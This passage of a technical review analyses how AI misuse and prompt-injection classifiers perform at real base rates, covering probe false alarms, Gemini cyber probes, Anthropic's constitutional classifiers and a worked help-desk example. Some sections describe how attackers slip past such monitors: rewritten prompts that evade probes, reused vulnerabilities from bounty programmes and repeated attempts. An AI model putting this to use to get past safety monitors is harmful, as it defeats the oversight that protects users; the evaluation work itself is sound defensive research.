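They also compared three ways of setting the threshold, none of which uses labels from the test:

1. The default threshold flags anything with a probability above 0.5.
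2. The training-application threshold flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training.
3. The test-application threshold flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the application where the probe will work.

The third requires no attacks, only traffic known to be harmless. If an operator set it on unlabelled traffic, any high-scoring attacks in that traffic would raise it.

### False alarms and detection by training set

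At the default threshold, probes trained with the recipe of Dong and colleagues flagged most text at the moment of attack. In seen applications, they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions. In new applications, the medians were 70%, 94% and 82%.

Kale and Vishwanath then switched to a regularised logistic regression and added different examples to the standard training data. The next table gives medians over the six models, with false alarms counted at the default threshold. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the probe flagged at the training-application threshold.

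| Training data | Twins flagged, seen | Twins flagged, new | Look-alikes flagged, seen | Look-alikes flagged, new | Attacks stopped, seen | Attacks stopped, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 39% | 96% | 82% | 94% | 76% |
| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 33% | 94% | 79% | 95% | 86% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 24% | 89% | 61% | 99% | 91% |
| + all moments of clean runs | 26% | 26% | 91% | 65% | 98% | 97% |
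| + look-alikes | 37% | 16% | 12% | 14% | 90% | 74% |
| + twins and look-alikes | 16% | 6% | 9% | 10% | 95% | 78% |
| + all of these and plain-text attacks | 17% | 6% | 11% | 10% | 96% | 82% |

Adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% in seen applications and from 39% to 24% in new ones. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45% and 33%. The two training sets are the same size, so the difference comes from the kind of negative added. The full set of additions is also small. In seen applications, it added between 1,500 and 1,950 negatives to at least 12,457 existing ones.

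Training probes on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on other look-alikes in the same format. It also cut false alarms on harmless instructions in applications seen during training from 85% to 42%, although no probe was trained on harmless instructions. The benefit only partly carried over to other formats. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, and training on look-alikes reduced the share flagged in seen applications from 92% to 49%.

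In seen applications, the full training set also improved the ranking of real attacks above their clean twins, raising AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. In new applications, AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and the share of plain-text attacks caught at the default threshold fell from 89% to 58%. Much of the drop in false alarms there seems to come from lower scores overall, which have the same effect as raising the threshold.

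Results also varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications. Compared with the original probe, training on the new data raised detection from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 59% to 54% for Nemotron-Nano-9B.

The probe whose harmless training text was only clean runs stopped 97% of successful attacks in new applications, more than with any other training set. The published results don't show how much normal traffic this probe flags at the same threshold, so a developer who cares mainly about detection and is considering skipping the look-alikes can't tell whether it caught more attacks partly by flagging more traffic overall.

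### Traffic with attacks in 1% of tool outputs

To estimate the overhead of running a probe, Kale and Vishwanath simulated traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. They assumed that the second check takes one second and detects every attack it receives. "Matched" in the table means the full set of additions.

| Threshold | Probe | Checks per million, seen | Attacks stopped, seen | Checks per million, new | Attacks stopped, new |
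|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Original probe | 315,000 | 100% | 290,000 | 100% |
| Default | Regression, standard data | 211,000 | 100% | 144,000 | 99% |
| Default | Regression, matched data | 74,000 | 99% | 41,000 | 88% |
| Training application | Original probe | 20,000 | 79% | 60,000 | 80% |
| Training application | Regression, standard data | 45,000 | 91% | 42,000 | 69% |
| Training application | Regression, matched data | 21,000 | 95% | 37,000 | 82% |
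| Test application | Original probe | 18,000 | 86% | 23,000 | 87% |
| Test application | Regression, standard data | 23,000 | 86% | 26,000 | 82% |
| Test application | Regression, matched data | 31,000 | 94% | 21,000 | 74% |

A million tool outputs contain 10,000 attacks. The original probe flags 315,000 outputs at the default threshold, so its precision can't be above 3.2%, and the second check would run for about 88 hours. With matched data, precision could reach 13.5% and the checks would take 21 hours.

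At the training-application threshold in seen applications, detection rose from 79% to 95%. Kale and Vishwanath attribute most of this gain to the change of classifier, because the regression on standard data already detected 91%. However, the regression on standard data needed more than twice as many checks as the version with matched data, so the 91% and 95% figures do not compare detection at the same number of checks.

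The probe trained on matched data did worse than the original in new applications when the threshold came from the test application. It stopped a median of 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for the original, with similar drawbacks. The original probe was ahead for every model except Gemma-4-31B, out of six. According to Kale and Vishwanath, a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs is higher than the scores of most clean twins, so the shortcut causes few false alarms, and most successful attacks still score above the threshold. The shortcut may even help in this simulation because attacks in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments. The original probe could lose some of its lead on real traffic, where attacks may not be so predictable.

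The number of checks needed also depends on how often normal tool outputs include harmless instructions. If half of them did, the original probe would need a projected 81,000 checks per million in new applications at this threshold, compared with 45,000 for the new one.

The shortcut also appeared in a filter that Kale and Vishwanath trained on only the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, so the embeddings alone did not cause it. The filter flagged 81% of look-alikes in seen applications when trained on standard data, but only 4% when trained on matched data. In new applications, the filter trained on standard data stopped 99% of successful attacks at the test-application threshold, more than any probe. AgentDojo's fixed attack phrases probably explain much of that success, because the same filter caught none of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

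### Holding out whole datasets

Clean twins require control over the benchmark, because someone has to run each task again without the attack. Developers who combine existing datasets can instead leave one out of training and test on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, which included injections, harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

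In ordinary cross-validation, which splits every dataset between training and testing, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin also trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. Across the four models tested, AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower with the second method.

Some of the errors depend on which harmless text the probe was trained on. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of business emails from Enron when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, eleven of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its embedding with 89% accuracy. Single-class datasets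 don't fully explain the gap, though, because it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

The class ratio did not cause the problem. The probe already weighted both classes equally, and two other ways of balancing them changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The threshold caused part of the problem. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 for all of them raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. But changing the threshold does not improve how well the probe ranks examples, and AUROC was only 0.655 on one held-out dataset.

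Fomin also tried to remove the dataset information from the embeddings by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21.4 on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The directions that identify datasets apparently overlap with those that identify attacks. This points to the training data as the main source of the failure, with the embedding making it hard to correct afterwards. The evidence is weaker than a comparison with clean twins, because a held-out dataset can differ from the others in its attacks, harmless text and format at the same time.

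### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) studied a different task, distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones about the same subject. For example, one request might be for help spreading malicious software, and its partner for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

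For each of five models, Schwarz built a probe from the difference in means, w = μ₊ − μ₋, between 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. He set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it. On a broad test, AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999, and the probes blocked at most 1.2% of harmless requests. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, AUROC was 0.701 to 0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless ones.

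A badly placed threshold does not fully explain this. When Schwarz kept the direction and chose a new threshold on some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the other pairs was still 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but harmful requests on some topics scored lower than harmless requests on others, so a single threshold for all topics misclassifies many requests.

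The embeddings did contain the distinction between harmful and harmless text. For the three models on which Schwarz trained new classifiers with matched pairs, AUROC on other pairs was 0.980 to 0.995, and the average of the two error rates fell to between 4% and 11%. The failure therefore came mostly from the direction learned from broad training data. However, a classifier that used only word counts also reached an AUROC of 0.955 after training on matched pairs, so the language models may have worded the harmful and harmless versions differently in ways that real users would not.

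Schwarz also found a better direction without matched pairs, by using a separate collection of about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and adjusting the difference between the class averages for covariance. AUROC on the 70 pairs was 0.945 to 0.974. With thresholds set on the same collection, two covariance-based versions caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The new method changed the data, the formula and the way of reading the embeddings at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the wider range of harmless requests alone. On three other sets of pairs, detection ranged from 56% to 91%.

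## Misuse classifiers on live chatbot traffic

Kale and Vishwanath built their traffic from a benchmark, so they could choose how many attacks it contained. A company that runs a public chatbot can't control this. It receives a huge number of prompts, doesn't know how many come from people who mean harm, and has to decide immediately which to refuse. Large developers now use misuse classifiers for this, each screening conversations for one kind of harm, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

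Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published accounts of their misuse classifiers in 2026, but neither account gives enough information to calculate precision. Google DeepMind measured the error rates of probes for its Gemini models on labelled prompts, which don't show the base rate of misuse in real traffic. Anthropic ran its classifier for a month on real traffic to one of its Claude models, which gives a flag rate, but that traffic was not labelled.

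### Ordinary prompts, hard negatives and attacks

The Gemini probes use the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, this is a difficult field because attackers' prompts look much like the questions of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like everyday programming questions. The Google DeepMind team therefore tested the probes separately on three kinds of prompt:

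1. Ordinary prompts come mainly from user traffic, with personal details removed. The main test set has 33,132 short ones, all about coding.
2. Hard negatives are harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Security experts collected and labelled the short ones.
3. Attacks are harmful requests. Separate sets contain short prompts, very long prompts, conversations of several turns, and prompts rewritten to get past a monitor.

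The team took its ordinary training prompts from one Google product and its test prompts from another to imitate the shift from development to deployment. It also set thresholds on non-coding prompts. The false-positive rate could well be lower on everyday chat than on the coding test, because coding questions are more similar to the attacks.

Prompt length also affects how often a probe flags harmless prompts. The probe the team selected for further work scores every token (a word or part of a word), takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the score for the whole prompt. A long prompt has more stretches in which harmless text can score too high, just as a long agent session gave the AlignmentCheck monitor more steps to misjudge. The selected probe flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.23% of very long ones, which average over 900,000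 tokens. A design the team rejected flags 1.12% of the short prompts and 82% of the long ones, so testing on short prompts alone would have missed the problem.

### How the threshold weighs the errors

To compare classifiers, the team uses a weighted average of three error rates:

weighted error = (50 × F_ordinary + 2 × F_hard + 5 × M) / 57

F_ordinary is the share of ordinary prompts that a probe flags, F_hard is the share of hard negatives that it flags, and M is the share of attacks that it misses. The weights reflect the team's view that attacks are very rare and that a probe should almost never flag an ordinary prompt but may occasionally flag a hard negative.

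The team also sets each probe's threshold by minimising this average on validation data. It lists only short ordinary prompts and short attacks as validation data, so in practice it minimises 10 × F_ordinary + M. Raising the threshold reduces this sum if recall falls by less than ten percentage points for each point cut from the false-positive rate. The weight on hard negatives doesn't affect the threshold and is used only to compare finished classifiers on the test data.

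A weight of 10 to 1 on error rates is not a ratio of costs. The expected cost of errors per prompt is (1 − π) × C_FP × F + π × C_FN × M, so the weights imply

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − π) / 10π

The rule treats a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is. An operator who knows how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, but doesn't know the base rate, can't tell whether 10 to 1 is a sensible weighting.

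### Precision on 100,000 prompts

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 short prompts, of which 100 are attacks and 1,000 are hard negatives. The selected probe misses 8.58% of short attacks, so it catches about 91. It also flags 6.71% of the hard negatives, or 67, and 0.7% of the 98,900 ordinary prompts, or 692. Of the 850 prompts it flags, 91 are attacks, so its precision is about 11%.

Ordinary prompts produce 91% of the false flags, although the probe is almost ten times less likely to flag an ordinary prompt than a hard negative. With ten times as many hard negatives, precision would fall to 6.6%. The probe misses 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of attacks rewritten to get past a monitor. If all 100 attacks were rewritten this way, the probe would catch 58 of them, and its precision would be 7%.

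The next table shows the same calculation for other classifiers. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve code, and the team had it search for new probe designs. "Prompted" means Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads the text and classifies it.

| Classifier | Attacks caught | Hard negatives flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Precision | Published test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 91 | 67 | 692 | 11% | 2.64% |
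| AlphaEvolve probe | 90 | 54 | 99 | 37% | 2.53% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 141 | 297 | 17% | 2.04% |
| Selected design, weight on misses cut from 5 to 1 | 83 | 20 | 208 | 27% | 0.88% |

The first two probes have almost the same test error, and the team found no significant difference between their designs on that measure. On this traffic, however, the AlphaEvolve probe has over three times the precision and nearly the same recall. (The published 0.1% behind its 99 false flags is a rounded figure, so its precision could be anywhere from 31% to 47%.)

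The test error is the weighted error from the formula above, calculated on the test sets. It would equal the share of misclassified prompts only if traffic were 88% ordinary prompts, 3.5% hard negatives and 9% attacks. The published totals fit a plain average of the test sets within each kind, so half of the ordinary prompts would also have to be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Public chatbots are unlikely to have such traffic. The selected probe misclassifies 0.77% of the 100,000 prompts above, and ordinary short prompts account for 90% of those errors but only about 12% of the published test error.

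Readers also cannot compare test errors that use different weights. The team first tried a weight of 1 on missed attacks but dropped it because the probes missed too many. The version with that weight, in the last row of the table, has only a third of the selected probe's test error, yet it misses 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of rewritten ones instead of 42%. A single weighted number is reasonable for choosing among dozens of designs, but an operator needs the separate error rates.

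### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial conversations that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, and then reduced the compute it needs.

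Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations. In a sample of 100,000, for example, the threshold would be the score that only 100 conversations exceed. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require labels. If some of the 100 are harmful, the false-positive rate is a little below 0.1%.

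The same threshold can flag a different share of other traffic. Two of the systems calibrated in this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic (real queries from Anthropic's users). Cunningham and colleagues therefore also tested their final system in a shadow deployment. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran it on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused, but did not act on its decisions. A shadow deployment includes the real mix of harmless queries and inconveniences nobody. But it blocks nothing, so attackers have no reason to change their prompts, and the test can't show how they would react to the classifier.

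| System | Harm it screens for | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 44% |
| 2025 improved system | The same | 1.74% |
| 2025 improved system | Chemical weapons only | 0.38% |
| 2026 rebuild of the 2025 design | All four kinds | 0.073% |
| 2026 single classifier | All four kinds | 0.038% |
| 2026 two-stage system | All four kinds | 0.036% |
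| 2026 final system | All four kinds | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent fall of 87%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of individual queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so it has more chances to trigger a refusal than a single query does. The older system also covered only one kind of weapon.

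A fairer comparison is with Anthropic's own rebuild of the 2025 design, from which the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. This comparison is still inexact because the systems guarded different models. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its main advantages are that it costs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt system and may be more resistant to attack.

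### What a flag rate reveals

Suppose q is the flag rate and π is the fraction of queries that are attacks. The false flags can't outnumber all the flags, so the false-positive rate f is at most q/(1 − π), which is close to q when attacks are rare. The final Anthropic system therefore has a false-positive rate of at most about 0.05% on real traffic, and calculating this bound requires no labeled queries. The Gemini probe's 0.7% is 14 times as high, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's classifier is better, because coding questions are much closer to cyberattacks than most chat is to nuclear weapons.

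The classifier's precision is πr/q, where π is the fraction of queries that are misuse, r is recall, and q is the fraction of queries flagged. If we know r and q but not π, precision could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows a million queries with 500 flags, assuming a recall of 0.90.

| Attacks in a million queries | True flags | False flags | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
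| 1 | 0.9 | 499 | 0.050% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

All four rows fit the published flag rate of 0.05%, as would a classifier that picked 500 queries at random. A low flag rate means that few harmless users are flagged, but it doesn't measure how many attackers get past the classifier.

Anthropic could estimate precision by having people read a random sample of the flagged queries. Outsiders can only calculate it for assumed base rates. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harm, gives precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper confidence limit for the false-positive rate, so the calculated precision stays below 100% even if the test finds no false positives. For Anthropic's classifier, the assumed base rates would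 have to be much lower, because at a 1% base rate, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean the classifier catches at most one attack in twenty.

### Two sets of chemistry questions

A low flag rate over all traffic can also hide a high false-positive rate for a small group of users. When Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifier on harmless exam questions, it flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test at school and college level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written for graduate-level specialists.

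Real chemistry conversations gave a result nearer the low end. Claude by itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 such conversations from WildChat, and the classifier blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38% for general traffic.

These figures are compatible because few people ask graduate-level chemistry questions. If the classifier flags 26% of such conversations, they can make up at most 1.5% of all traffic, because a larger share would by itself push the overall rate above 0.38%. In a university chemistry department, where such conversations might be most of the traffic, the same classifier at the same threshold would be close to useless.

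Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the classifier's limited ability to process difficult chemistry, and expect them to decrease as models improve. Calibrating on general chat won't reveal these errors. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two fine-tuned classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

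### Two stages and the base rate

In Anthropic's two-stage system, a smaller classifier screens everything and passes about 10% to a larger one, which decides what to refuse. If the first stage has a recall of r₁ and passes a share s of the traffic, the base rate at the second stage is

π₂ = πr₁ / s

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attack and the first stage catches 98% of attacks. Passing on 10% of traffic raises the base rate among the passed exchanges to about 1 in 1,000. The final system passes on 5.5%, which would raise it to about 1 in 560.

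A higher base rate at the second stage does not guarantee higher precision. The harmless exchanges that reach it look suspicious, so its false-positive rate on them will be higher than on ordinary traffic. Suppose the first stage forwards 10% of harmless exchanges, and the second stage would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges if it screened everything. If the two stages' errors were independent, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.01%. If the first stage forwarded every harmless exchange that the second would flag, the combined rate would stay at 0.1%. The second stage would then wrongly flag 1% of the harmless exchanges it received, which cancels out the tenfold rise in the base rate.

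The production refusal rate was 0.036% for the two-stage system and 0.038% for the single classifier, so the first stage may have removed few false positives. This evidence is weak because the second stage was also built on a newer model than the single classifier.

The compute savings are more certain. The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second, so screening all traffic with the first and a tenth of it with the second uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute that the second would use alone. The final system replaces the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. This brings the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

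An attack that the first stage lets through never reaches the second, so the system's recall can't be higher than the first stage's. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The Google DeepMind team instead uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower test error than either model alone, though the error bars overlapped.

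The flag rate of a two-stage system depends on whether escalations count as flags or only refusals do. Anthropic's final system escalates 5.5% of traffic and refuses 0.05%, so the two rates differ by a factor of 110. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives an extreme example, a detector for AI agents that can allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. In the same run, its recall is 94.77% and its false-positive rate 11.70% if referrals count as flags, but 0.80% and 1.51% if they don't.

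Operators can also raise the base rate without a first-stage classifier, by checking only the moments when an attack would do the most damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against impersonation, for example with a callback before a large money transfer. It describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 0.1% of harmless interactions. If 0.1% of all interactions are attacks, the defence's precision is 47%. If it runs only on requests for large transfers, and 1% of those are attacks, precision rises to 90%, provided the error rates stay the same.

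### When almost every input is an attack

Developers also pay red teamers to try to get past their classifiers, and nearly everything red teamers send is an attack. If 99% of the prompts sent to the Gemini probe were short attacks, its precision would be above 99.9%, but flagging every prompt would give 99% precision. About 90% of the prompts the probe didn't flag would be attacks.

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack method obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

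| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rebuild of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

If the final system blocked every other query in that row, one success in 198,000 queries would be a recall of 99.9995%. But a vulnerability can be reused. If the person who found it then sent 10,000 more prompts of the same kind and all of them worked, recall over the whole stream would fall to 95%, with the same classifier and threshold. As with the copied phishing template, average recall depends on what the attacker chooses to send.

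The two-stage system's robustness also depends on who is attacking it. Nobody in the reward programme found a method that worked against it on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were no harder to break than the rebuilt 2025 design, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems were spread at random across their queries, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. They counted only queries from people whom the classifier had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude those who used the free access for other purposes.

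### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^T

The Gemini probe misses 8.58% of short attacks. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one attack past the probe is 59% after 10 attempts and 90% after 26. Keeping that chance below 1% over a thousand attempts would require a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000.

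The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A classifier with a fixed threshold gives the same result every time it receives an identical prompt, so a retry counts as a new attempt only if the attacker changes something. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. In the 2025 red teaming, over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Suppose half of all requests succeed 52% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is 26%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the true chance for a randomly chosen request is 50%.

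Attackers who learn from their failures could succeed more often than the formula predicts. The Google DeepMind team tested this with an automated attacker on 100 requests, running each one 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the monitor missed it and the model's answer was truly harmful. Even with feedback after every attempt, the attacker did worse over ten attempts than the formula predicts for ten independent first attempts. When it could also see successes and failures from other runs, it did negligibly better than the formula predicts. Human attackers may learn faster than this program did.

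Retries also affect how much protection a classifier gives if it lets some harmful answers through. Sharma and colleagues imagine a harmful project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With their classifier, they assume that attackers get full answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest, which lowers the success rate per step to 77%. Over 50 steps, this cuts the chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000. But the calculation allows only one attempt per step. With three independent attempts, the success rate per step rises to 99.99% without the classifier and 98.8% with it, and the classifier cuts the chance of finishing by less than half. They present the calculation only as an illustration, and acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking again.

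Repeated attempts leave a record of refusals, since most of them fail. The Google DeepMind team suggests combining probes with safeguards applied to users instead of single prompts. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifier blocked about 95% of attacks in automated tests, so an attacker who tried 20 times would get about 19 refusals. A typical user would need thousands of conversations to get that many. But a chemist who asked 20 questions like those in GPQA would get about five, so an operator who suspended accounts after a few refusals would also suspend chemists.

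## How to test whether a result holds at the deployment base rate

A labelled test set gives a detector's error rates but not the base rate, and live traffic gives a flag rate but no labels. A developer who wants to know how a detector will perform in use has to combine the two. One workable order is:

1. State a range for the base rate and the mix of examples, and a target for precision.
2. Work out how many harmless cases the test needs.
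3. Fix the threshold, then measure error rates for each kind of example.
4. Calculate precision and alerts over the whole range.
5. Check whether scores on live traffic fit the test results.
6. Audit some of the cases that the detector did not flag.
7. Decide whether the remaining questions need reweighting, retraining or new data.

To illustrate the arithmetic with a hypothetical example, a company uses a classifier to catch account-takeover requests, which are help-desk tickets from outsiders posing as employees who need a new password. The classifier gives each ticket a score from 0 to 1.

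### The range and the target

Last year investigators confirmed 120 takeover requests among 60,000 tickets, a rate of 0.2%. They probably missed some, and attackers may become more or less active, so the company plans for rates from 0.1% to 1%. The hard negatives are genuine password requests, which make up 10% to 30% of harmless tickets, depending on the month. About half of the known attacks follow a script and half are tailored to a particular employee. The help desk will keep reading alerts if at least one in five is real.

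The company writes all this down before testing, because anyone who has already seen the results can pick a base rate that flatters them.

### How many harmless cases to collect

The precision formula, solved for the false-positive rate, gives the highest rate that meets a target precision P:

largest false-positive rate = πr(1 − P) / [P(1 − π)]

At the lowest base rate of 0.1%, with a hoped-for recall of 0.80 and P = 0.2, this is 0.32%.

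A detector with false-positive rate f has probability (1 − f)^n of flagging none of n independent harmless tickets. This probability falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a test with no false flags puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the false-positive rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless tickets with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.32% takes about 940.

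These minimum sizes assume that the test produces no false flags. If the detector's true rate were 0.16%, half the limit, it would still produce at least one false flag in 940 tickets 78% of the time, and one false flag raises the upper limit to 4.7/n. With 7,500 tickets, the same detector would have about an 84% chance of passing.

A small test with no false positives doesn't establish that most flags will be correct when harmful messages are rare. *SITO* covers six kinds of harm, with 115 to 118 harmless English messages for most of them, and in three categories the commercial detector flagged no harmless messages. The paper uses two-sided Wilson intervals, whose upper limit after zero false flags in n harmless messages is about 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.2% here. If 1% of messages are harmful and the false-positive rate is 3.2%, only about one flag in five is correct.

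All these limits assume independent cases. Tickets from one employee resemble each other, so five tickets from each of 1,500 people contain less information than one from each of 7,500. A common correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the 7,500 tickets count as 3,750, and the chance of passing falls to roughly 60%. In the extreme case, 3,000 near-copies of 30 messages count as 30, and the upper limit is 10% instead of 0.1%.

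Developers often account for clusters by resampling whole clusters, but this fails when a test has no false flags, because every resample also has none. Counting each cluster as one case is a cautious alternative. *SITO* acknowledges that its intervals may be too narrow because it built some harmless messages by editing harmful ones and generated others in batches of five. The company avoids the problem by taking one ticket per employee.

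### Error rates for each kind of example

The company uses tickets from an earlier period to set the threshold at 0.9 and keeps it fixed. It then runs the detector on 7,500 new harmless tickets and 300 attacks. Each scripted attack is based on a different script.

| Kind of ticket | Tested | Flagged | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.11% to 0.35% |
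| Genuine password request | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Scripted attack | 200 | 190 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Tailored attack | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

The test has to use the decision rule that will run in deployment, because a model can rank cases well and still make bad decisions. In *SITO*, the detector's risk score for gambling harm perfectly separated the harmful English test messages from the rest (AUROC 1.000), but the detector's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

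Reporting results separately for each kind of message also shows where the errors are. *SITO* found false flags on 5.8% of harmful messages rewritten to remove the harmful part, on 1.3% of legitimate messages about the same topics, and on none of 358 warnings, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. Recall was 95.1% on messages from perpetrators but 63.6% on reports from third parties.

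Recall and false-positive rates are better than F1 for comparing groups with different class balances, because F1 depends on the class balance. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) tests programs that decide whether two supplier records belong to the same corporate family. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.986 on pairs with identical names (97.3% real matches) and 0.185 on pairs that share only a distinctive word (10.2% real matches). The best program's recall was 100% on identical names, 49.9% on names that share only a distinctive word and 4.2% on names with nothing in common.

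In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a threshold set on artificial test data and applied it to real files. Their detector looks for code that a language model wrote or changed. They set the threshold at the score that 1% of 2,031 human-written files exceeded, then used it unchanged on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as human-written. The four versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of these files, within the intended limit of 1%.

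The rate varies widely between programming languages. The version with the lowest overall rate flagged 4.31% of files in Dart, one of the less common languages. Xu and colleagues also report false-positive rates of 9% to 10% for short blocks of code and 17% for single lines, at separately tuned thresholds. They warn that developers would have to calibrate any highlighting of suspicious lines separately.

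This is good evidence about false positives, but the old repositories contain no AI-written code, so recall and precision on real code remain unknown. On artificial test files, at a 1% false-positive rate, the simplest version caught 80.1% of files written entirely by models it had not seen in training, but only 5.7% of human files in which a model had filled gaps. If 5% of files involved AI and the false-positive rate on real code were 0.6%, precision would be about 88% at 80.1% recall and 33% at 5.7% recall.

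### Precision and alerts over the range

The help-desk detector's overall false-positive rate rises from 0.38% to 0.74% if password requests make up 30% of harmless tickets instead of 10%. Its recall is 77.5% when there are equal numbers of scripted and tailored attacks.

| Base rate | Password requests among harmless tickets | Alerts per 1,000 tickets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.8) | 17% (11% to 25%) |
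| 0.1% | 30% | 8.2 (5.7 to 11.8) | 9% (6% to 14%) |
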